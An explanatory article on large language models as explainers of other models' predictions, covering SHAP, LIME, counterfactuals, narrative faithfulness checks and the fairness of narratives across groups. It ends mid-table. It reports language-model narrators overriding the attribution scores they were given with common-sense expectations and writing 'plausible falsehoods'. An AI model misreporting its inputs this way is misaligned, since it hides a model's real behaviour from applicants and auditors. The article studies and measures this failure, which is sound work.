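# Explaining model predictions with large language models: attributions, counterfactuals and rationales

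## What is being explained, and what can a language model add?

A machine-learning model that scores loan applications or sorts film reviews into positive and negative gives no reason for its answers. Explaining a prediction means giving an account of why the model returned that output for that input. The model being explained is the target model, and whatever produces the account is the explainer. For a long time, explainers were mostly statistical procedures that returned numbers or highlighted words. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A language model can turn the numbers into sentences, estimate them from examples, rewrite an input so that the prediction changes, or write a reason directly. It is much less clear how often these explanations are true of the target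 model.

MYCIN, an early medical system built at Stanford, identified bacteria by applying written rules, so it could explain a conclusion by printing the rule it had used: if the organism is gram-negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, observe that people had already settled the hard questions in such rule-based systems. Models that learn from data have no rules to print, and even the small network in that paper has 941 adjustable weights. Researchers therefore turned to simple approximations of complicated models and, in language processing, to highlighting the words that mattered. From about 2018, as Sun (2026) recounts in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some also built systems that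 wrote their reasons as free text.

### One loan application, explained three ways

The following example and its figures are invented. A bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default, and rejects anyone who scores 0.5 or higher. One applicant scores 0.62. The model uses four features: the ratio of debt to income, a missed payment last year, time in the current job, and income.

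A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how far it moved the prediction, and in which direction. The scores start from a base value, here 0.22, which is the model's average prediction when it has no information about the applicant. The debt ratio adds 0.25, the missed payment 0.18 and the short employment 0.05, while the income takes off 0.08:

$$0.22 + 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.05 - 0.08 = 0.62$$

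Scores like these can come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

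where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and $f_x(S)$ is the output to expect from the model when only the features in *S* are known. The square bracket holds the change that comes from learning feature *i* as well. The fraction in front weights the groups so that every order of learning the features counts equally. Order matters because features interact. If the debt ratio comes first, it might lift the expected risk from 0.22 to 0.52. If it comes last, when the missed payment and the rest have already raised the figure to 0.42, it adds only 0.20. The score of 0.25 is the average over all 24 orders.

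The scores always sum to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

with $\phi_0$ as the base value. This is the additivity property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one set of additive scores has it together with two other properties. One is that a missing feature gets a score of zero. The other is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

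Additivity makes SHAP scores look more exact than they are. Most models cannot run with missing features, so the software has to estimate what the model would predict if a feature were unknown, and common versions do this as if the features were independent. Income and debt-to-income ratio are related, so the way the software handles that dependence affects how much of the prediction it attributes to each. The number of groups of features also doubles with every added feature, so most implementations sample groups instead of computing the whole sum, although a faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

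*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs the target model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Unlike SHAP scores, they need not add up to the prediction.

A counterfactual explains the same decision by showing how a change to the input would reverse it. If we lower the applicant's debt ratio, leave the other three features alone and run the model again, the score is 0.41, which is below the cut-off, so the bank would now lend. We have to run the model again because subtracting the debt ratio's attribution of 0.25 from the original score of 0.62 would wrongly predict 0.37.

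Wachter and colleagues gave this kind of explanation its standard form, also with a loan: the bank refused you on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted you on £45,000. Their definition asks for the smallest change that produces the other outcome. To find it, they search for an altered input $x'$ that keeps

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

as low as possible. The first term penalises missing the desired output $y'$, and λ rises until the search gets close enough to it. The second term is the distance from the original input, and their preferred version divides the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies. By this standard the invented counterfactual may overshoot, since 0.41 is some way under 0.5 and a smaller cut in debt might have been enough. There may be other routes across the line too. That this one leaves the missed payment untouched is no evidence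 that the missed payment was irrelevant, a point that Wachter and colleagues make about race and other protected attributes.

None of this requires the applicant to know how the model works inside. That was much of the appeal for Wachter and colleagues, who were writing about people's rights under European data-protection law.

The remaining form is the rationale, a reason in free text. For this applicant it might read: "The applicant is likely to default because debt is high relative to income and a payment was missed last year." This is easy to follow, but a language model could have written it after reading the four SHAP scores, or after reading only the application form and the word "refused". The rationale would deserve very different amounts of trust in these two cases, even though the wording would be the same.

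### What a language model can do, and from what evidence

The most direct use of a language model is narration, in which it turns attribution scores computed by another method into prose, called a narrative. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, do this for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. Their prompt contains the forecast, the nine input features, the SHAP values in order of size, background on the domain, and figures for the model's usual accuracy. The reply is limited to six bullet points and 200 words. The aim is to help the intended readers of SHAP output, most of whom lack the statistical literacy it requires.

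A narrator's only information about the model being explained is the scores. In the loan example, it cannot check whether 0.25 is the right score for the debt ratio, and it has no information on why the model treats debt as it does. If the narrative describes the applicant as financially overstretched, that comes from the language model's general knowledge about borrowers. The narrator can also get a sign or a ranking wrong, and such mistakes are separate from any errors in the scores.

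A language model can also estimate the scores. It is given a list of inputs with the target model's output for each, and infers what drives those outputs. This relies on in-context learning, the ability to perform a task from instructions and examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, tested this ability, typically with 10 to 100 examples per prompt.

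Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, applied in-context learning to explanation. They make small random changes to the features of the input being explained, and put 16 of the altered versions into the prompt with the target model's output for each. The language model then ranks the features by importance. Their sample prompts label the features A to F, so the language model has to work from the numbers and cannot use what it learned in training about debt or criminal records. In another version, the prompt contains explanations from a method such as LIME or SHAP, and the language model follows these examples to explain a new case.

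Sixteen examples is very little evidence by the standards of the older methods. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies for a single LIME explanation of a tree-based classifier. Kroeger and colleagues justify the small number partly by assuming, as LIME does, that the target model is almost linear near the input. They also choose their examples from a pool of 10,000, preferring those on which the target model is most confident. The target model may therefore still run thousands of times, although the language model reads only a few of the results.

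Some setups give the explainer even less information. One method compared in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) gives a language model a prompt and another model's answer to it, and asks for an importance score for each sentence of the prompt. With one input and one output, there is no variation to learn from, so the scores can only reflect which sentences would normally matter for an answer like that. The paper distinguishes this black-box setting from a grey-box one, in which the explainer can also read the probabilities that the target model assigned to its output. Standard LIME needs those probabilities when the target is a language model.

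Language models have an obvious advantage in writing altered inputs. A program can lower a debt ratio by changing a number, but it can't alter a film review that way. Wachter and colleagues had already noticed the difficulty with images, where the nearest input that changes the prediction tends to be one that would never occur. A language model can rewrite the review so that it still reads like a review. It usually starts from one input and one prediction, so its edit is a guess about what the target model responds to. The edit becomes evidence only when someone runs the target model on the new text. The flip rate is the share of such edits that change the prediction.

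For a rationale, too, the language model often has only the input and the output to go on. In predict-then-explain, one of three arrangements that Sun describes, one step produces the answer from the input, and a later step writes a reason from the input and the answer. The second step doesn't have to draw on how the first produced the answer. In the loan case, this is the explainer that reads the form and the word "refused". It will probably mention debt and missed payments, even if this particular model ignored both, because lenders generally care about them.

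When the target model is itself a language model, it can give a reason for its own answer, called a self-explanation. It might then have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks, but this needs to be tested.

Finally, a language model can choose the explanation method. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual, while an auditor who wants to know what counted most needs an attribution. Few people will phrase either request in those terms. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) lists interpreting users' questions among the main uses of language models in this field. *InterroLang* (2023) is a dialogue system that works this way: users ask questions in conversation, and the system runs operations such as computing attributions or generating a counterfactual. In this role, the language model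 needs to understand the question and the available operations. It needs no knowledge of the target model, because whatever the user learns about the prediction comes from the operation that ran.

All of these jobs involve only the target model's inputs and outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that attribution methods show which inputs matter but not what the model does with them. They add that two models with identical behaviour can be running quite different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. Some researchers therefore give the explainer the target's activations, the internal numbers a network computes on the way to its output. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes explainers that learn to answer questions such as which inputs activate a given direction in a given layer. The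 answers used for training come from procedures run on the target model itself.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train an explainer without such answers. One language model describes an activation in text, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The descriptions become more informative during training, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*. They also contain false statements about the text the target model was reading, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of these does not fall with training. Access to a model's internals can therefore give an explainer more information, but its explanations may still be false.

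### Faithful, plausible, useful for prediction

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the target model's prediction depended on. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible it seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were conflating the two and that doing so is dangerous.

Suppose the bank sends the applicant this reason: "You have only recently started your job, and your income is not yet secure enough to support the loan." A loan officer would find this plausible, but short employment accounts for only 0.05 of the score, the least of the three features that raised the risk, and income lowered the risk. The letter omits the debt ratio, which contributed the most. An applicant who believed the letter might stay in the job for another year, reapply with the same debts, and be refused again. Jacovi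 and Goldberg give a harsher example, in which a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

Readers' approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. The usual tests change the input instead. If an explanation is faithful, deleting the words it marks as important should weaken the prediction (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should preserve it (sufficiency). Neither test is conclusive, partly because text with words missing is unlike the target model's normal input. Sun argues more broadly that nobody can observe the model's true reasoning, so every measure of faithfulness is a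 proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Every explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere, so users need to know whether it is faithful enough for the model and the kind of input at hand.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the target model's output on other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, test it in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained cases and then predict the model's output on new ones, such as whether it will refuse another applicant. In counterfactual simulation, they see one case with its output and explanation, then predict the output after an edit, such as giving the same applicant less debt. The explained cases and the test cases have to differ, or the explanation can reveal the answer. The test also needs a comparison with people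 who saw the same examples unexplained, and it needs to include enough of the model's mistakes that a person can't score well by giving the correct answer without thinking about the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models used in place of people are prone to something similar.

An explanation can help people with their own task even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

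## Do language models report attribution scores accurately?

A language model that describes attribution scores works from a finished table, so anyone who has the table can check the description against it. Stronger models make few mistakes. When Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models for *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction for 98.6% of the features it described, and GPT-4o-mini for 71.2%. When models do make mistakes, they tend to report a surprising score as an unsurprising one, which makes the error hard to notice.

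### From prediction to prose

Much of this research uses the pipeline in *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). First the target model makes a prediction. In that study, a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, predicts one of two outcomes, such as whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk. Software then computes a SHAP score for every feature, ranks the features by the size of the score, ignoring sign, and keeps the top four. The resulting table lists each feature's name, SHAP score, value in this case, average value in the training data and a short description.

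For the loan applicant in the previous section, with some invented feature values, the main columns might look like this:

| Rank | Feature | This applicant | Average | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt-to-income ratio | 48% | 30% | +0.25 |
| 2 | Missed payments last year | 1 | 0.2 | +0.18 |
| 3 | Income | £31,000 | £36,000 | −0.08 |
| 4 | Months in current job | 7 | 52 | +0.05 |

The table goes into a prompt, along with an explanation of SHAP, a description of the data, the predicted probability and two sets of rules. The format rules require about ten sentences of connected prose, without lists. Under the content rules, the language model must make each feature's rank and direction clear and briefly suggest why the feature might have had that effect. The language model then writes the narrative.

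Choosing only the top features keeps the story short but loses information. The loan model has four features, so nothing is lost there. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model with 17 inputs. The top four made up 72% of the total size of an applicant's scores on average, and the narrator did not receive the remaining 28%.

### Checking the prose against the table

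Suppose the language model writes this about the applicant:

"The model puts the risk of default at 62%, mainly because debts amount to 48% of income. One missed payment last year also raised the risk considerably. The applicant's below-average income of £31,000 raised the risk further, since it leaves little to spare for repayments. Seven months in the current job raised it slightly."

To check this automatically, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens give the text to a second language model, the extractor, which does not see the SHAP scores. For each feature it returns the rank that the prose implies, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and the value, if the prose gives a number. A simple program then compares these entries with the table:

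| Feature | Rank in prose | Rank in table | Sign in prose | Sign in table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1 | 1 | + | + |
| Missed payments last year | 2 | 2 | + | + |
| Income | 3 | 3 | + | **−** |
| Months in current job | 4 | 4 | + | + |

The income sentence has the wrong sign. Income lowered this applicant's score by 0.08, perhaps because a lower income means smaller debts at any given debt ratio. For each kind of entry, the accuracy is

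$$\frac{\text{entries that match the table}}{\text{entries the extractor found in the prose}}$$

so this narrative gets 4/4 for rank, 3/4 for sign and 4/4 for value. Rank accuracy is the harshest of the three measures, because two features that swap places count as two errors. Value accuracy is lenient. If the narrative had called the income "low" without giving a figure, there would have been nothing to compare.

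The check also can't test the clause "since it leaves little to spare for repayments", because the prompt asked for a reason and the language model supplied one from its general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to catch bad reasons with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. This worked on isolated sentences, where perplexity rose for all but five of the 47 reasons the researchers rewrote to be less sensible. It failed on reasons taken from whole narratives based on false tables, probably because the narrators had made those reasons sound plausible.

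The extractor can misread the prose, so the researchers tested it too. They shuffled the scores among the features before generating 60 narratives, and the extractor flagged every one. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that team members had written by hand. Seven of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, so only one was a false alarm. The samples are small, and GPT-4o both wrote the shuffled narratives and served as the extractor, but the result is good enough to make the method usable.

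Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then compared four language models from 2024 on three datasets: football matches, German credit applications and students' exam results. Sign accuracy was at least 96% for all four, about the same as for the human writers. Rank accuracy was lower, from about 82% for Llama 3 70B to 93% for GPT-4o. These results were partly due to the detailed prompt, since a shorter prompt with the same data lowered rank accuracy to between 64% and 80%, and sign accuracy to between 77% and 92%.

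In their most revealing experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the four features and flipped every sign, so that a table might show goals reducing a football team's chance of an award. A language model that followed its instructions would have reproduced the false signs almost every time. Instead, the models "corrected" some of the scores, and between 15% and 31% of the signs in their narratives matched the original table. In the student data, they did this most often for past course failures, where the false sign was hardest to explain because it meant that more failures helped a student pass.

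The corrections in that experiment happened to be right, but real tables contain surprising scores too. A target model may have learned something odd from its data, and the explanation needs to include it. If the narrator replaces the odd score with what common sense suggests, the explanation hides behaviour an auditor would want to find.

### Sending errors back for rewriting

Since the check is automatic, a system can run it and request corrections before any reader sees the text. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built such a system from several agents, which are language models or programs with separate jobs. The narrator writes and revises the text. The evaluator extracts ranks, signs and values from it, compares them with the SHAP table and reports each feature that has an error and the type of error. For the loan narrative, it would report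 an error in the sign of income. A critic can then tell the narrator that income lowered the risk and that the sentence should be changed to match.

He and Martens made two versions of the critic. One is rule-based and fills in fixed instructions from the table. The other uses a language model to condense those instructions into feedback. They tested both, and a version with no critic, on 100 narratives, 20 from each of five datasets covering student performance, football, German credit, diabetes and stroke. The target models were again random forests. All the systems started from the same drafts by an older DeepSeek model, and He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evaluator, 30 of the 100 drafts contained at least one error.

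The table shows how many narratives the evaluator still counted as unfaithful after two rewrites. Each row gives the results for one language model, which ran all the agents that needed one.

| Language model | Evaluator only | With rule-based critic | With language-model critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 8 |
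| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 13 |
| All five (of 500) | 67 | 42 | 44 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no critic had the best result, reducing its errors from 30 to 3. The narrator still had the SHAP table in its prompt, and Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the correct entry once told which feature was wrong. The other three models benefited from explicit instructions. Phrasing those instructions with a language model was not clearly better than using rules, so the rules, which cost less, are the better choice.

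The differences between the columns for Claude are smaller than they look, because the evaluator sometimes reported errors that were not there. One football narrative listed its features in the right order but described their effects as "slightly" and "minor", so the extractor had no clear basis for deciding which was larger. When He and Martens read the remaining failures, they concluded that all three designs worked about equally well with Claude. They also ran the system with the rule-based critic for ten rounds, after which 27 narratives across the five language models were still flagged, 23 of them because the evaluator had misread them.

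Missed mistakes would be worse than false alarms, because the evaluator that drives the rewriting also produces the final count, so any mistake it misses counts as a success. He and Martens did not look for missed mistakes, relying instead on the 2024 validation, in which there were none. They also had all five language models extract the entries and vote. This reduced the number of flagged narratives for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but it made DeepSeek's results worse in most designs, because models that extracted less accurately outvoted one that extracted well.

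Asking for better prose undid much of the improvement. He and Martens added an agent that looked only for awkward transitions and poor flow. With it, 149 of the 500 narratives were still unfaithful after two rewrites, whichever critic the system used. For example, the agent would suggest moving a feature that lowered the prediction so that the features that raised it came together, which improved the flow but meant the order no longer matched the scores. Accuracy also fell when narratives had to cover eight features instead of four. With the rule-based critic, GPT-5's final rank accuracy fell from 97% to 83%, but DeepSeek's fell by only one point.

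Comparing extracted entries with a table works for SHAP scores, but some explanations aren't ranked lists. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model as the judge. It reads the narrative and the explanation method's original output, which may be a description of a heat map over an image, then accepts or rejects the narrative and gives a reason. They tested three open models with 14 to 30 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers read the first drafts themselves and judged between 22% and 41% of them faulty.

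Accuracy depended heavily on which model judged the drafts. Qwen3 30B judged 95.2% of the drafts by gpt-oss 20B correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 14B judged 76.3% of the same drafts correctly. Accepting every draft would have been slightly more accurate than using DeepSeek-R1 14B, since 77.8% were sound. A second language model is therefore not a reliable safeguard until someone has measured how many errors it misses.

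### A credit decision explained backwards

Pratama and Tseng's August 2026 audit shows what can happen when a system doesn't check its output. The model they explain combines several others to predict loan defaults. For each applicant, they put the SHAP and LIME scores on a common scale, average them, and give the four largest results to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft released in 2023. They also tell Phi-2 the applicant's details and whether each of the four features raises or lowers the risk, and ask for two or three sentences.

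The audited applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The target model put the probability of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest driver, with a score of +0.33, but Phi-2's narrative omitted it. The narrative instead attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan to start a venture. Of these, only home ownership status had raised the predicted risk. The other three had negative scores, so the narrative reversed their direction. Age was also not among the four drivers in the prompt.

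This is one case from a small, old model, and Pratama and Tseng do not estimate how often such reversals happen. It does show that a restrictive prompt and deterministic output do not guarantee accuracy. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, but this only makes the same mistake recur every time. They propose three checks that need no further language model if the system can identify the features and directions in the text: every feature named must be in the list supplied, every direction must match, and the largest driver must appear. This narrative fails all three, so a lender could send a fixed template instead.

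Pratama and Tseng also found that the scores differed between attribution methods. When scores were averaged over many applicants, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but agreed only weakly on the order of those eight. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43. The two methods put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order and 8 in opposite orders. With so few features, this much agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

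The direction of some scores also varied from applicant to applicant. Income pushed the prediction in its more common direction for only 53% of the applicants examined. Some of that variation may be genuine, since an income that is high enough for a small loan can be too low for a large one.

A narrative that reverses a sign misreports its table whether or not the score is stable, so this instability doesn't explain the failed narrative, though Pratama and Tseng present it as part of the reason. They also suggest that a language model's strong associations about credit, such as between ventures and risk, can override the numbers in its prompt. This explanation is better, and it agrees with the false-table experiment of 2024. The disagreement between SHAP and LIME causes a different error, because even a perfectly accurate narrative would give the applicant a different account of what mattered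 most depending on which method had filled in the table.

### Do some groups get worse explanations?

If language models replace surprising scores with expected ones, applicants with surprising scores will get more false explanations. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether this affects some social groups more than others. They used four datasets, which covered credit, employee turnover in Saudi Arabia, school performance and law school admission. From each dataset they took 100 people whom the target model had classified unfavourably. Each narrative covered the top three features.

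The target models never used protected attributes such as sex, race, age or health. The researchers gave these attributes to the narrator in one condition, withheld them in a second, and changed only one of them in a third. This let them separate the effect of a label such as "female" from the effect of the other features in women's profiles.

Across the four datasets, the five narrators had these accuracies when the prompt included the protected attributes:

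| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (November 2026) warns against using language models to narrate predictions from tables at all. One of its arguments is that splitting numbers into pieces of text destroys information about their size. The high value accuracies suggest that this matters little when the language model only has to copy numbers from a sorted table. The paper also warns that language models bring in associations from their training, and this fits the sign errors well. In 86% of those errors, a feature that had helped the person appeared as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible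 falsehoods", and the income sentence in the loan narrative is an example.

A language model can make these errors more often for some groups than others even when it isn't influenced by sex or age. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. Of the women, 53% had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men, so the narratives reported the most important feature's direction correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees. Relabelling the younger ones as older barely changed it, because their work experience had triggered the error.

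For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, even though the prediction model had assigned them to remedial classes. In these cases, Mistral Large and Ministral sometimes presented favourable features as risks. One narrative described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past".

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy, mainly because they made few errors. However, what Claude's narratives mentioned still differed by group. In the law school data, 38% of its narratives for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% fell to 10%. These disclaimers were true, but they left less room for the explanation within the 250-word limit. Narratives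 with a disclaimer mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for those without one.

GPT-4o-mini's mentions of health were more harmful. It mentioned health in 28% of narratives for students in poor health and 2% of those for other students. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it.

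Tone also differed, but by less. Van den Bulck and colleagues scored each narrative from −1 to 1 by counting positive and negative words. In the school data, GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and relabelling girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. A word count is a crude measure of tone, and nobody tested whether readers would notice a difference of this size. But relabelling changed nothing else in the prompt, so the result is good evidence that the label caused the difference.

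Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in mentions and tone. It did not remove the errors triggered by work experience and other features, and in one case it added more. GPT-4o-mini told some employees with outside job offers that they had few offers, in 20 of 38 cases without the protected attributes and 6 of 38 with them. Only the two most accurate models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the attributes were withheld. With 100 people per dataset, smaller differences could have gone undetected.

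A check of ranks, signs and values would catch the reversed work experience and the false job offers. It would miss a needless disclaimer or a gloomier tone, because neither contradicts the table. Coverage measures also miss some errors. The narratives from *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system that also draws on retrieved documents, mention features that make up 94% of the total size of the SHAP scores, but a narrative can mention a feature and still get its direction wrong.

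### When the table is wrong

All these checks assume that the table is correct. Suppose that the bank's model ignores time in the current job, but applicants who have recently changed jobs are more likely to have missed a payment. Some versions of SHAP account for such correlations and can still give time in the job a score of 0.05, because a short time in the job is evidence of a missed payment. A narrative that attributes a small increase in risk to the short employment would then pass every check but mislead the applicant.

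To find this error, someone has to change the months in the job, keep everything else the same, and rerun the target model to see whether the prediction changes. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. Its system drafts an explanation from SHAP and other tools, splits it into separate claims, and tests the doubtful ones by editing the input and rerunning the target model. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail. The targets were three models that play Crafter, a survival game, each trained to prefer different goals, so general knowledge of the game is not enough to explain a particular move.

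They measured faithfulness by counterfactual simulation, in which a language model predicted the target's moves and its predictions were compared with the actual moves. The predictions were correct 17% of the time without the tests and 46% with them. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft and revise it, without new runs of the target, gave only 18%.

The tests made the system process about 2.6 times as much text per question, and they can reject true claims. If an applicant has both heavy debt and a missed payment, and either would be enough for a refusal, changing only one leaves the decision the same, even though the model responds to both.

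Kim and colleagues found much less benefit on ordinary tables of data. They used three familiar datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, and scored whether each explanation predicted the direction in which an edit would move the target's output. A language model with no access to the target or to any attribution scores reached 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the full system and 0.5 for guessing. It did well because the target models had mostly learned relationships that anyone would expect, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. When the researchers removed each target model's most important feature and retrained the model, the unaided language model's score fell, while the system that tested its claims stayed level at 0.71.

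## Can a language model work out which features mattered?

When nobody has computed attribution scores, a language model has to infer them, and its success depends mainly on how much of the target model's behaviour it is given. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 received 16 altered versions of an input, with the target model's output for each, and ranked the features far better than chance but less well than LIME. In a 2026 study of loan decisions, three later models received only one borrower's details and one prediction. On average they named between 6% and 23% of the four most important features, where random guessing would get 17%.

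### Three ways to ask

Kroeger and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt, all for target models that choose between two classes. The first kind contains the 16 slightly altered copies described earlier, with the target model's output for each. The copies are balanced between the two classes where possible. The prompt can list the altered values or only the changes from the original. Listing the changes worked better, probably because the language model did not have to do the subtraction itself.

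A shortened prompt of this kind, with invented numbers, might look like this:

```
A model sorts cases into class 0 or class 1 using six features, A to F.
Each line shows changes to one case and the change in the model's output.
```

A +0.12  B -0.03  C +0.05  D -0.10  E +0.02  F +0.04   output -1
A +0.10  B +0.08  C -0.11  D +0.06  E -0.05  F -0.02   output -1
A -0.09  B +0.07  C +0.10  D -0.08  E +0.03  F +0.05   output  0
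A -0.13  B -0.06  C -0.04  D +0.09  E -0.07  F +0.01   output  0

Which five features matter most? Reason it through, then give
only their names on the last line, most important first.
```

An output of −1 means the prediction switched from class 1 to class 0. It switched on both lines where A rose and on neither line where A fell. No other feature separates the two pairs of lines so cleanly, so A is the best candidate for the most important feature. Four lines are too few to rank the other five.

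The second kind of prompt contains the same data and adds a procedure. The language model takes the features one at a time, rates each from 0 to 100 for its influence on the output, and inserts it into a running ranking.

The third kind replaces the altered copies with a few other cases (four in the main experiments). Each case includes the target model's output and a ranking from a method such as LIME or SHAP. The new case comes last, with its ranking left blank.

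### Scoring a ranking

If the true order of importance is known, the explainer's ranking can be compared with it directly. Let $T_k$ be the *k* features that really matter most and $E_k$ the *k* features that the explainer puts first. Feature agreement is the share they have in common:

$$\text{FA}_k = \frac{|E_k \cap T_k|}{k}$$

Rank agreement is stricter and counts a feature only if it is in the right position. With $t_j$ and $e_j$ as the features in position *j* of the two rankings,

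$$\text{RA}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[e_j = t_j]$$

where the bold 1 equals one if the two features match and zero if they don't. Suppose the true order for a loan applicant is debt ratio, missed payment, income, and the explainer answers debt ratio, income, missed payment. Feature agreement is 3/3, but rank agreement is only 1/3.

Kroeger and colleagues used these two measures for logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They took the features with the largest coefficients as the true answer. A neural network has no such list, so for networks they used two prediction gaps, which measure how far the output moves when small random noise is added to some of the features:

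$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(x')| \quad \text{with noise on the top } k \text{ features only}$$

$$\text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(x')| \quad \text{with noise on all the other features}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original output, $f(x')$ is the output for a noisy copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over 10,000 copies. If the explainer has found the features that matter, the gap for important features (PGI) should be large and the gap for unimportant ones (PGU) should be small.

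### What GPT-4 could do

The main experiments used four datasets with 4 to 13 features each. The target models predicted whether blood donors would return, whether defendants would reoffend, whether credit-card holders would default and whether people earned over $50,000. For each dataset, Kroeger and colleagues explained 100 predictions from a logistic regression and 100 from a neural network with three hidden layers.

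The table gives rank agreement for logistic regression, combined over the top one, top two and top three features. The gradient method uses the model's internals to calculate how steeply the output changes with each feature.

| Explainer | Blood donors | Reoffending | Credit default | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step guidance | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
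| SHAP | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Random order | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

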